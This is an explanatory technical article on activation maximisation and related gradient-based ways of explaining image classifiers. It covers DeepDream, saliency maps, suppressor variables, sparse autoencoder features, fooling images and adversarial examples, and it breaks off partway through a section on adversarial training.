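# Activation maximisation and other ways of explaining a classifier by optimising its input

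## Background: classifiers, input gradients and learning in sequence

Activation maximisation is a way to study a trained neural network by building an input for it. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while a computer gradually changes an image to make a chosen value the network computes as high as possible. If that value is the score for a class, such as "banana", the finished image should show what the network responds to as a banana. The method was named in 2009 and reached the general public in 2015 through the dream-like pictures of DeepDream. It is still used, for example in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies it to computational pathology, the analysis of tissue images by computer. Researchers disagree about whether such images explain how a classifier treats ordinary photographs.

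### From pixels to probabilities

A digital image is a grid of numbers, each from 0 (black) to 255 (white) in the common 8-bit format (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A colour image has three such grids, called channels, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns one number per class.

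The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A lecture slide from Stanford (2025) works this through for an image of just four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes:

| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Bias | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
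| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The slide shows 61.95 for the ship, which is the sum before adding the bias. The numbers in the last column are class scores, or logits. The classifier chooses the label with the highest score, so it labels this image a dog.

A deep network stacks many layers of this kind. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. Most of the early work on images used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The last layer still produces one score per class.

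To turn class scores into class probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

Here $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the image $x$, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

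### Weight gradients and input gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which an output would change if that number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed.

Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. For an image $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the usual loss is $-\log p_y(x)$, which is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct class nearly all the probability and grows large when it gives that class very little. Training moves the weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient of this loss,

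$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial \left(-\log p_y(x)\right)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats this over a great many images. Differentiating the loss with respect to the class scores makes the effect plain. The slope is $p_y - 1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for any other class $c$, so training presses the correct score up and all the others down, each in proportion to the probability it currently takes. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule, carries these slopes back through the layers to every weight.

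The same method also gives the input gradient, $\partial S_c(x) / \partial x$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that their optimisation differs from training because it changes the image and keeps the weights at their trained values. The input gradient has the same shape as the image, with one slope for each pixel in each channel. For the four-pixel classifier, the input gradient of the cat score is the row of cat weights, whatever the picture. In a deep network it changes from one picture to the next, because the nonlinear functions make the effect of one pixel depend on the values of others.

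### The bare search

The search starts from an image of random pixel values. It computes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to that image, adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the run. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, give an update rule that for a class score reads

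$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial S_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

with $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ the step size. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent; training, which lowers a loss, is gradient descent.

On the four-pixel image, one step towards "cat" with $\epsilon = 10$ changes the pixels from 56, 231, 24 and 2 to 58, 226, 25 and 22, and raises the cat score from −96.8 to −53.8. Each further step of the same size adds another 43. Because the classifier is linear, the score would rise without limit if pixel values were unrestricted. Within the permitted range, it stops at 587.6, when the pixels are 255, 0, 255 and 255. The classifier still labels that image a dog, because the dog score has also risen, to 921.2, and the update rule does nothing to limit it.

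Step size matters more in a deep network, where the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current image. A step that is too long can overshoot the peak and land somewhere lower, while very short steps waste computation. Practitioners choose the step size by trial and error. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, found that one value worked for all the units (single neurons or channels) in a layer. The DeepDream tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, divides the gradient by its standard deviation so that steps stay comparable when the raw slopes are tiny or huge. It takes 100 steps of 0.01 and clips the pixels to a fixed range after each one.

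The starting image determines which local maximum the search reaches. Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel at random. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image for their network, and added that average back at the end. A search that starts from a photograph may need to alter it only slightly before the network's label changes. Nguyen and colleagues mention a school bus that the network labels an ostrich after such a change.

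The search can stop at a target score, after a fixed number of steps, or when the score has almost stopped rising, as Erhan and colleagues chose. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps for every image, on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Under any of these rules, the maximising input is usually a local maximum at best, where small changes no longer raise the score but a very different image may score higher. Without further constraints, the search also tends to end in fine-grained noise, because the objective does not favour images that resemble photographs.

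### From preferred stimuli to DeepDream

Neuroscientists had been running similar searches on living cells for decades. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. The bar was the cell's preferred stimulus. Nguyen and colleagues present activation maximisation as the equivalent experiment for artificial networks.

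DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write the physiologist's problem as finding, among the permitted stimuli, the one that maximises a cell's firing rate. This is mathematically the same problem as activation maximisation, but physiologists cannot backpropagate through an animal's nervous system. ALOPEX, a method that experimenters tried early on in the frog's visual system, instead makes random changes to the stimulus and correlates them with changes in firing to estimate which direction increases the response. Other laboratories have used genetic algorithms, which create new stimuli from those that drew the strongest responses. Genetic algorithms keep many candidates at once, so they are less likely to get stuck on a local maximum.

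Some difficulties carry over too. Many sensory cells fire faster whenever contrast goes up, so an unconstrained search mostly just raises the contrast. The natural remedy is to hold the total energy of the stimulus constant. DiMattina and Zhang also report a theorem about layered networks in which each response function always increases, no layer is wider than the one before it and the weight matrices are non-degenerate. In such a network, no stimulus strictly inside the permitted range can be a peak, so the best one lies on the edge, as the cat image did with its pixels at 0 and 255. They warn that the optimal stimulus may reveal little about a cell's function if nobody has explored the cell's responses to other stimuli.

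Erhan and colleagues extended the search to deep networks. They searched for an image instead of collecting the training images that excite a unit most, because with a collection one has to decide how many images to keep, and it is hard to see what they share or which part of each one matters. The networks had been trained without labels on 2.5 million small images of handwritten digits or on 100,000 patches of natural scenes, each 12 by 12 pixels. After every step of the search, they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training examples, the same kind of constraint as the physiologist's fixed energy. For digits, the search produced shapes like malformed numerals for some units in the third layer. For natural scenes, it produced gratings and corners.

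Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern to the other units, and it mostly excited the unit it was made for. This is fair evidence that these units had a dominant preferred pattern, though only for very small images. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the earlier data had been easy.

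Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to class outputs rather than hidden units. A network trained on labelled images has one output per class, so it is clear which number to maximise. Earlier researchers working with a network trained without labels had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right unit. Simonyan and colleagues' classifier had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs, and its first guess was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images, a respectable error rate for 2013. They penalised large pixel values during the search and judged by eye that the classes were recognisable in the resulting pictures, which often mixed several aspects of the object in one frame.

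Two years later, the method reached a wider audience through *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They showed a banana pattern emerging from random noise once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Their images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, and they suggested that perhaps the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. They based this guess on the pictures and reported no check of the training data, but the example became a standard illustration of how the method might expose a classifier's mistakes.

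The same post described the variant that made the technique famous. This variant starts from a photograph, uses a layer instead of a class, and amplifies whatever that layer already responds to, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike with every pass. Two weeks later the three released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015).

### Explaining a class and explaining a decision

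Activation maximisation produces an image that shows what the network has learned about a class, not why it called a particular photograph a boat. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes interpretation, which translates an abstract concept, such as a class, into a form people can inspect, from explanation, which picks out the features of a given example that contributed to the decision about it.

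The saliency map is the oldest of the common tools for single decisions in deep image classifiers, and it uses the same input gradient. Simonyan and colleagues compute the gradient of the class score once, at the photograph in question, and leave the photograph alone. The saliency of a pixel is the size of its slope, ignoring the sign; in a colour image they take the largest of the three channels:

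$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column and $k$ its channel. Displayed as a picture, $M$ is bright where a small change would move the score most. One backward pass is enough, against hundreds for a class image.

However, a pixel's slope does not measure how much the pixel contributes to the score. In the four-pixel example, the fourth pixel has the largest cat weight, 2.0, and so the highest saliency, but its value is only 2, so it adds 4 points to the cat score. The second pixel subtracts 115.5. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car detector, whose gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car.

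### Learning in sequence

All of this assumes that the classifier has finished training. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to data from earlier ones. The variant most relevant to classifiers is class-incremental learning, in which new classes arrive in batches and the model must eventually tell all of them apart. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a system that first learns about cats and dogs, later learns about cows and horses, and must then also distinguish cats from cows.

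Neural networks are bad at learning tasks in sequence. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found the opposite in simple networks, where even brief training on new data wiped out most of what the network had learned, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). McCloskey and Cohen noted that people forget far less in such conditions, and called the effect catastrophic. Catastrophic forgetting is now the usual name for a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

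Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured this forgetting on handwritten digits, split into five pairs that a network learned one after another. At the end, the network classified 19.89% of test images correctly across all ten digits, averaged over 20 runs. The same network reached 98.17% when it trained on all the digits together for the same number of steps, so it had ample capacity for the task. A network that recognised the last two digits perfectly and none of the other eight would score about 20%, so the forgetting was close to complete. The likely reason is the training loss, because while the network trains on eights and nines, every step lowers the scores of the other digits, and there are no images of threes to raise the score for "three" again.

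## Which score is maximised, and what its maximum shows

A search for a class image can maximise the class score, the class probability or its logarithm. It usually also subtracts a penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ from that quantity to keep pixel values small, where $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the squared length of the image and $\lambda$ is a chosen strength. In the table, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image.

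| Target | The search maximises | Gradient of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | $S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ | $\nabla S_c$ |
| Class probability | $p_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ | $p_c \left( \nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j \right)$ |
| Log-probability | $\log p_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$ | $\nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j$ |

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score. Montavon and colleagues define the method with the log-probability.

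A logarithm preserves order, so without the penalty the same images maximise the probability and its logarithm, but the search for them proceeds differently. At a random starting image, a classifier with 1,000 classes may give each class a probability of about 0.001, which makes the slope of the probability about a thousandth of the slope of the log-probability. Both slopes approach zero as the probability approaches 1, whereas the class score can keep rising.

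Simonyan and colleagues preferred to maximise the score because a class's probability can rise just from the scores of other classes falling. The sum in the last column of the table causes this by pushing the image away from whatever supports the competing classes. A search for "lemon" can thus succeed partly by removing evidence for the other 999 classes, and the result need not look much like a lemon. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking.

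*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports the same difference in image quality but gives another possible explanation, that the softmax function is hard to optimise through. The logarithm of the probability, which is usually easier to optimise, gave no better images than the probability itself. This counts somewhat against that explanation, although the logarithm also flattens out near its maximum. The article adds that the probability works well when a strong generative model keeps the images realistic. Image quality is therefore a poor reason for choosing one target over the other, and a better reason is that their maxima mean different things.

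### Shared and distinguishing features

Take an input of only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with the scores

$$S_1 = 3a + b, \qquad S_2 = 3a - b.$$

Suppose the classes are two breeds of dog. The number $a$ measures how much fur is in the picture, and $b$ runs from drooping ears (negative) to upright ears (positive). Let the input $(a, b)$ have length 1, so $a^2 + b^2 = 1$.

The first score grows fastest in the direction $(3, 1)$, so its maximum is at $(3, 1)/\sqrt{10}$, or about $(0.95, 0.32)$, where the score is 3.16. Fur contributes 2.85 of that, but it adds the same amount to the other breed's score, which is 2.53 after upright ears subtract 0.32. The classifier therefore gives the first breed a probability of only 0.65.

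In the probability, the fur cancels:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{3a+b}}{e^{3a+b} + e^{3a-b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2b}}.$$

The probability depends only on $b$, so its maximum is at $(0, 1)$, all ears and no fur. The probability there is 0.88, although the score has dropped to 1. For the second breed, the score peaks at $(0.95, -0.32)$ and the probability at $(0, -1)$. The two breeds therefore have similar score images but opposite probability images. Replacing the fixed length with a norm penalty changes the length of the best input but not its direction.

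Maximising a breed's score shows what raises that score, which is mostly fur. To see how the classifier tells one breed from another, it is better to maximise the probability, which brings out the ears, though neither method produces a typical dog.

The probability image also depends on which other classes there are. If we add a third class, "truck", whose score is always 0, fur helps to rule out trucks, and the maximum of $p_1$ moves from $(0, 1)$ to about $(0.52, 0.86)$. The score image does not change. A classifier that learned only the two breeds could therefore yield a probability image that shows only ears, even if its score responds strongly to fur.

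### A part of the score that predictions do not fix

The term $3a$ in the example never affects a prediction. Changing it to $-3a$ in both scores leaves every input's probabilities the same, but moves the first score's peak to $(-0.95, 0.32)$, with as little fur as possible. Deleting the term instead moves the peak to $(0, 1)$. These three classifiers have different class images, although their predictions are identical for every input.

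Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the point for any softmax classifier. Let $g$ be any function of the input, and add it to every class score:

$$\tilde S_i(x) = S_i(x) + g(x).$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function $g$ of the input to every score leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. But it changes the gradient of each score by $\nabla g$, and since $g$ can be anything, so can the gradient. They conclude that individual scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

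The same manipulation works on a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an alteration to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, that leaves its probabilities unchanged. The test used heatmaps meant to show where in a photograph the network found a soccer ball. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the class scores pointed to the upper left corner of the photograph, while those computed from the probabilities did not change. Class images also depend on the gradient of the score, so the same alteration could plant a pattern in them.

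No one deliberately adds such a pattern in ordinary training, so it remains unclear why score gradients so often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that $e^{S_c(x)}$, suitably scaled, roughly models how likely the image $x$ is within class $c$. Activation maximisation would then find the peaks of this implied distribution. If the distribution resembles that of real images, the class image looks good, whether or not it has much to do with how the classifier separates classes.

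To test this, they trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term that pulled the implied distribution towards the real one, another had a term that pushed it away, and a further version penalised steep score gradients. They then ran gradient ascent on the class scores from random inputs and used a separately trained classifier to label the results.

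| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images that the separate classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Pulled towards the real distribution | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Pushed away from it | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Steep gradients penalised | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Accuracy varies by less than 6 percentage points and recognisability by more than 60. The clarity of a class image is therefore weak evidence of how good the classifier is. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared function, because the extra terms also changed the networks' predictions. None of the images looked realistic, and the gradient penalty, which is not designed to match the real distribution, produced the most recognisable ones. Srinivas and Fleuret did not explain that result. They advise against interpreting classifiers through score gradients unless the networks were trained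 with one of the two helpful terms.

In practice, training restricts the class scores more than the algebra does. The slopes of the loss with respect to the class scores add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the classes' last-layer weights. Weight decay, a common rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls that average towards zero. In a network trained this way, the average score over all classes stays near zero for any image, so a feature that supports every class equally has little influence. With a thousand classes, fur can still fill the class image of any one breed, because it supports many classes but not others, such as trucks or teapots.

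One way to check whether a pattern in a class image distinguishes that class from the others is to repeat the search on the log-probability, or on the class score minus the average score of all classes. Any function of the input that is added equally to every class score cancels in both. If a pattern dominates the image made from the class score alone but disappears from the new one, it does little to distinguish the class and is a poor explanation of why the classifier chose that class.

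The log-probability also has a weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple to the loss can change its slopes enormously while barely changing its values. Such a small ripple cannot turn a poor image into the best one, but it can create many local maxima where a search gets stuck.

### Weights and signals

A detector with a single output has no competing classes, and its maximising input can still mislead. The problem came up first in brain research, where people often trained a linear classifier on recordings and then read its weights as a map of where the relevant activity was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this fails. Suppose one electrode picks up the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

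$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{disturbance}, \qquad x_2 = \text{disturbance}.$$

The ideal detector, $x_1 - x_2$, removes the disturbance and returns the signal exactly. Its weights are $(1, -1)$, and the input of length 1 that maximises it is about $(0.71, -0.71)$, with a score of 1.41. The second electrode carries no signal, but a reader could easily conclude from this input that the signal appears as a rise at the first electrode and an equal drop at the second. A signal of strength 1 with no disturbance is $(1, 0)$, which scores only 1. The maximising input scores higher because it combines a signal of 1.41 with a disturbance of $-0.71$, which cancels part of the signal at the first electrode and so keeps the input within the permitted length.

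Suppose a network detects whether a lamp in a photograph is on. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the lamp and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall beside it. Daylight raises both, while switching on the lamp raises mainly $x_1$. A good detector subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$, so its maximising input is a glowing lamp against a black wall. The wall is black only because the network has learned to correct for daylight, but a viewer might conclude that the network associates lamps with dark rooms.

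A measurement that carries no information about the class can even dominate the maximising input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages in the first channel and the same average in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. The maximising input of length 1 would be about $(0.45, 0.89)$, with the larger value in the second channel.

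Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal, and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a detector with one output and weights $w$, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each measurement with the output:

$$\text{pattern} \propto \operatorname{Cov}(x, w^\top x) = \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the case of the two electrodes, with signal and disturbance independent, this gives a multiple of $(1, 0)$, as it should. The correction needs the data. The same weights $(1, -1)$ would mean something else if the two channels were independent of each other, because then each would contribute evidence of its own. Filter and pattern point the same way when the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, which neighbouring pixels of a photograph are not.

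Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). For each unit of VGG-16, a 16-layer relative of VGG19, they estimated the part of the input that carried the signal, subtracted it, and measured how well a linear formula could still predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the estimate is good, the remainder predicts little of the output. Estimates based on the unit's own weights worked to some extent in the first layer, but in the higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. Directions learned from data did much better in all layers. This suggests that the weights of most units in VGG-16 serve largely to cancel disturbances.

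They did not test class images, so extending the result from single units to a whole image is an inference. It is plausible because activation maximisation climbs the gradient, and the gradient of a deep network is a combination of these same weights. A class image probably contains many elements like the black wall.

Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to learn. The maximising input is a correct account of the function, because the lamp detector's score does fall if the wall grows brighter and nothing else changes. It is a wrong account of what lit lamps look like, or of which pixels carry information about them. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that people who ask for explanations, such as a doctor checking whether a model relies on the right tissue, nearly always want the second kind of account. They call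 a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A good model still has to correct for age, because baseline blood pressure depends on it. They also doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion. The detector's formula contains $x_2$, but on real data its output equals the signal and is statistically independent of $x_2$.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the importance that a range of explanation methods assign in such a case, and several of these methods also give the suppressor a nonzero value. For class images, one remedy is to make the search favour inputs that are likely in the real data. This would penalise a disturbance of $-0.71$ and move $x_2$ back towards its average.

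### Units, mixed responses and directions

Nguyen and colleagues define the search so that it can also maximise the activation of any hidden unit. If the unit is a channel, the search can maximise its activation at a single position or over the whole picture. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses whole channels, in a network called GoogLeNet.

Hidden units have no labels, so someone has to work out from the image what the unit responds to, and a single image can suggest the wrong answer. One of the units in the article produced a picture like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The article then describes optimising several images at once while rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to the texture of fur. Photographs from the data set broadly confirmed this, and those that activated the unit included one of a spoon with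 a similar colour and texture. However, rewarding differences can also introduce details that have nothing to do with the unit.

Some units respond to things that have no evident connection. For example, one unit in a higher layer of GoogLeNet responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single run of the search on such a unit produces an image of one of these things or a blend, and does not show that the unit also responds to others. This ambiguity extends to any class score that depends on the unit, since the unit may contribute to the score for "fox" without responding specifically to foxes.

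Single units may be the wrong thing to look at. An alternative is to maximise $v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the vector of a layer's activations and $v$ is a direction in that space. A unit is the special case in which $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A class score is another special case, since it is the dot product of the class's weights and the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. In *Feature Visualization*, maximising the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often produced images that looked meaningful, though less often than units did. According to the article, there was almost no way of knowing in 2017 which directions to choose.

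### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have since become a common way to choose them. The method rests on the idea that networks represent many more features than they have units. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains for language models, a network can do this by giving each feature its own direction, which is neither at right angles to the others nor aligned with any unit. Each unit then takes part in many features, which would explain the one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

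A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of a long list, and then rebuilds the vector from them. The one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns the 768 activations for a patch of an image into 8,192 features. With $h$ for the activations, $z$ for the features and $\hat h$ for the rebuilt activations, its training minimises

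$$\operatorname{MSE}(\hat h, h) + \lambda \operatorname{mean}(|z|).$$

The first term is the average squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises every active feature, so most features stay at zero for any given input. The procedure uses no class labels.

In vision models, some of the resulting features match a class and others match a part or property that classes share. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes one feature in bird photographs that was active mainly for gulls and similar birds, and another that was active mainly for a trait of the head and throat found in many species. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports meaningful features in several types of model. A classifier built on these features performed competitively on images unlike its training data.

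To visualise a feature, one maximises its value $z_i(x)$, passing the gradient back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the network to the pixels. The distinction between filters and patterns applies here too. The encoder's weights are filters that extract the feature from the activations, while the decoder's weights are patterns that describe how the feature appears in them. Because the search follows the encoder's gradient, an image of a feature may include things that the encoder merely subtracts.

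### From a class to its features

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combines these steps to trace a class to features and make pictures of them. The main experiment used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, including golf balls, churches, petrol pumps and chain saws. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 activations just before the network's final layer. To find the features that belong to a class, he averaged each feature over all images of that class and ranked the features by the size of the average. A feature averages near zero if it is rarely active, or if it changes sign from one image to the next, which can happen because this autoencoder allows negative values. On Imagenette, each class had one clearly dominant feature.

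He then maximised the chosen feature, starting from noise, with penalties on large pixel values and on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. For the dominant feature of the golf ball class, round shapes emerged first, followed by objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Heatmaps of a real photograph showed that one of the class's weaker features picked up the ball's surface texture and two others picked up parts of the golf club. A class image might blend the club into the rest, as the dumbbell images did with arms, but here the club appears separately.

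The autoencoder in *SALVE* is linear, so each feature, like each class score, corresponds to a direction in activation space. Where one feature dominates a class, the image that maximises the feature may be nearly the same as the one that maximises the class score. The method is more informative for features that several classes share. One such feature responded to towers, and was active for churches and for petrol pumps shaped like columns. To test its effect, Flovik weakened the final layer's weights in proportion to the feature's contribution to each activation. Accuracy on petrol pumps fell, while accuracy on churches hardly changed, presumably because the network can also recognise churches by details such as steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, which suggests that the network had been treating towers as evidence against chain saws.

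The tower case also shows a limit of the ranking, since a feature can be strongly active on images of a class without the classifier needing it for that class. Only the intervention revealed the difference. Suppressing the dominant church feature, by contrast, brought accuracy on churches close to zero and barely changed it on the other classes. Such interventions test whether a feature matters to the prediction, but not whether the synthesised picture depicts the feature correctly.

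With more classes, the features separated less cleanly. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier reached about 80% accuracy, one feature was strongly active for images of babies, boys and girls. Flovik attributes this to the simplicity of the autoencoder and expects newer designs to do better.

The features also depend on the training run. Ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data each learned a different set of features. Suppressing a class's dominant feature had nearly the same effect in all ten, so the classifier itself seems to rely on something in that layer to recognise the class. How that something is divided into features, each with its own picture, depends partly on chance in the autoencoder's training.

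## Hand-made constraints on the search

If nothing restricts the image, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise, whether it maximises a class score, a hidden unit or a sparse autoencoder feature. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, still list extreme pixels and structured high-frequency patterns among the method's problems. In a high-frequency pattern, brightness or colour changes back and forth within a few pixels. Much of the research on activation maximisation has gone into preventing such patterns.

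### Why the search ends in noise

One cause is the number of pixels. Close to the current image, the class score is roughly linear, so moving every pixel value by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps raises the score by about

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|.$$

Suppose the slopes average 0.001 points per grey level. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by one level, which nobody would notice, adds about 150 points. To gain as much from a patch of 1,000 values, the search would have to change each by 150 levels. Tiny changes spread over the whole image can therefore raise the score a lot.

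These changes look like noise because the gradient varies sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to layers that skip positions. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. Backpropagation through such a layer produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which gradient ascent adds to the image.

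Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on photographs, and the five for the finest patterns only 5.4. For both kinds to influence the next layer, the weights on the fine filters probably have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would exaggerate fine detail.

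### Fooling images and adversarial examples

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confident a classifier can be about images that people cannot recognise. They used a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs to recognise 1,000 classes, and a smaller network that classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%.

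Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It picked an image, mutated it at random, and kept the result if the network scored it higher for any class than the best image so far for that class. One version mutated each pixel independently. The other mutated a small formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, an approach that favours symmetry and repetition.

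With independent pixels, fewer than 50 generations were enough to produce static that the digit network labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder:

| Images shown to the ImageNet network | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Evolved with independent pixels, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Evolved with formulas, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Real photographs | 60.3% |
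| Real photographs that the network classified correctly | 86.7% |

Even when the pixels were independent, the search found images that the classifier assigned to 45 classes with 99% confidence. Gradient ascent on the class probability also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. High confidence is therefore not evidence that a maximising input resembles its class.

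The fooling images still contained features of their assigned classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated such a detail, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The network seems to add up local evidence without requiring the parts to form a single object. A second ImageNet network that differed only in its random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images on average. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to only about 20%.

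Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to what a classifier has to learn. A classifier models the probability of a class given an image, which requires only boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that photographs occupy, so an image deep inside the region can receive high confidence without being near any photograph. A model that also estimated how plausible an image is could reject such an image.

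They also tried adding fooling images to the training data as an extra class. On digits, 15 rounds of retraining gave no lasting protection. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learned to detect the drawing style, because it also assigned 45 of 70 formula-drawn pictures from an art website to the extra class, even though people had bred them to be recognisable.

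Much the same search, started from a photograph, can produce an adversarial example, such as the school bus labelled an ostrich in the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Activation maximisation that starts from a photograph can therefore mislead. The final picture may look like a sensible example of the class only because the photograph did, while invisible noise raised the score.

### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

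If tiny changes can no longer move the score much, the search has to make visible ones. Adversarial training aims for this by training the classifier on the worst small change to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the training loss, $\delta$ the change to the image and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. For each training image, an inner search finds a change that raises the loss as much as possible, and the weights then take a step that lowers the loss on the altered image. For a small $\epsilon$, the inner maximum is roughly

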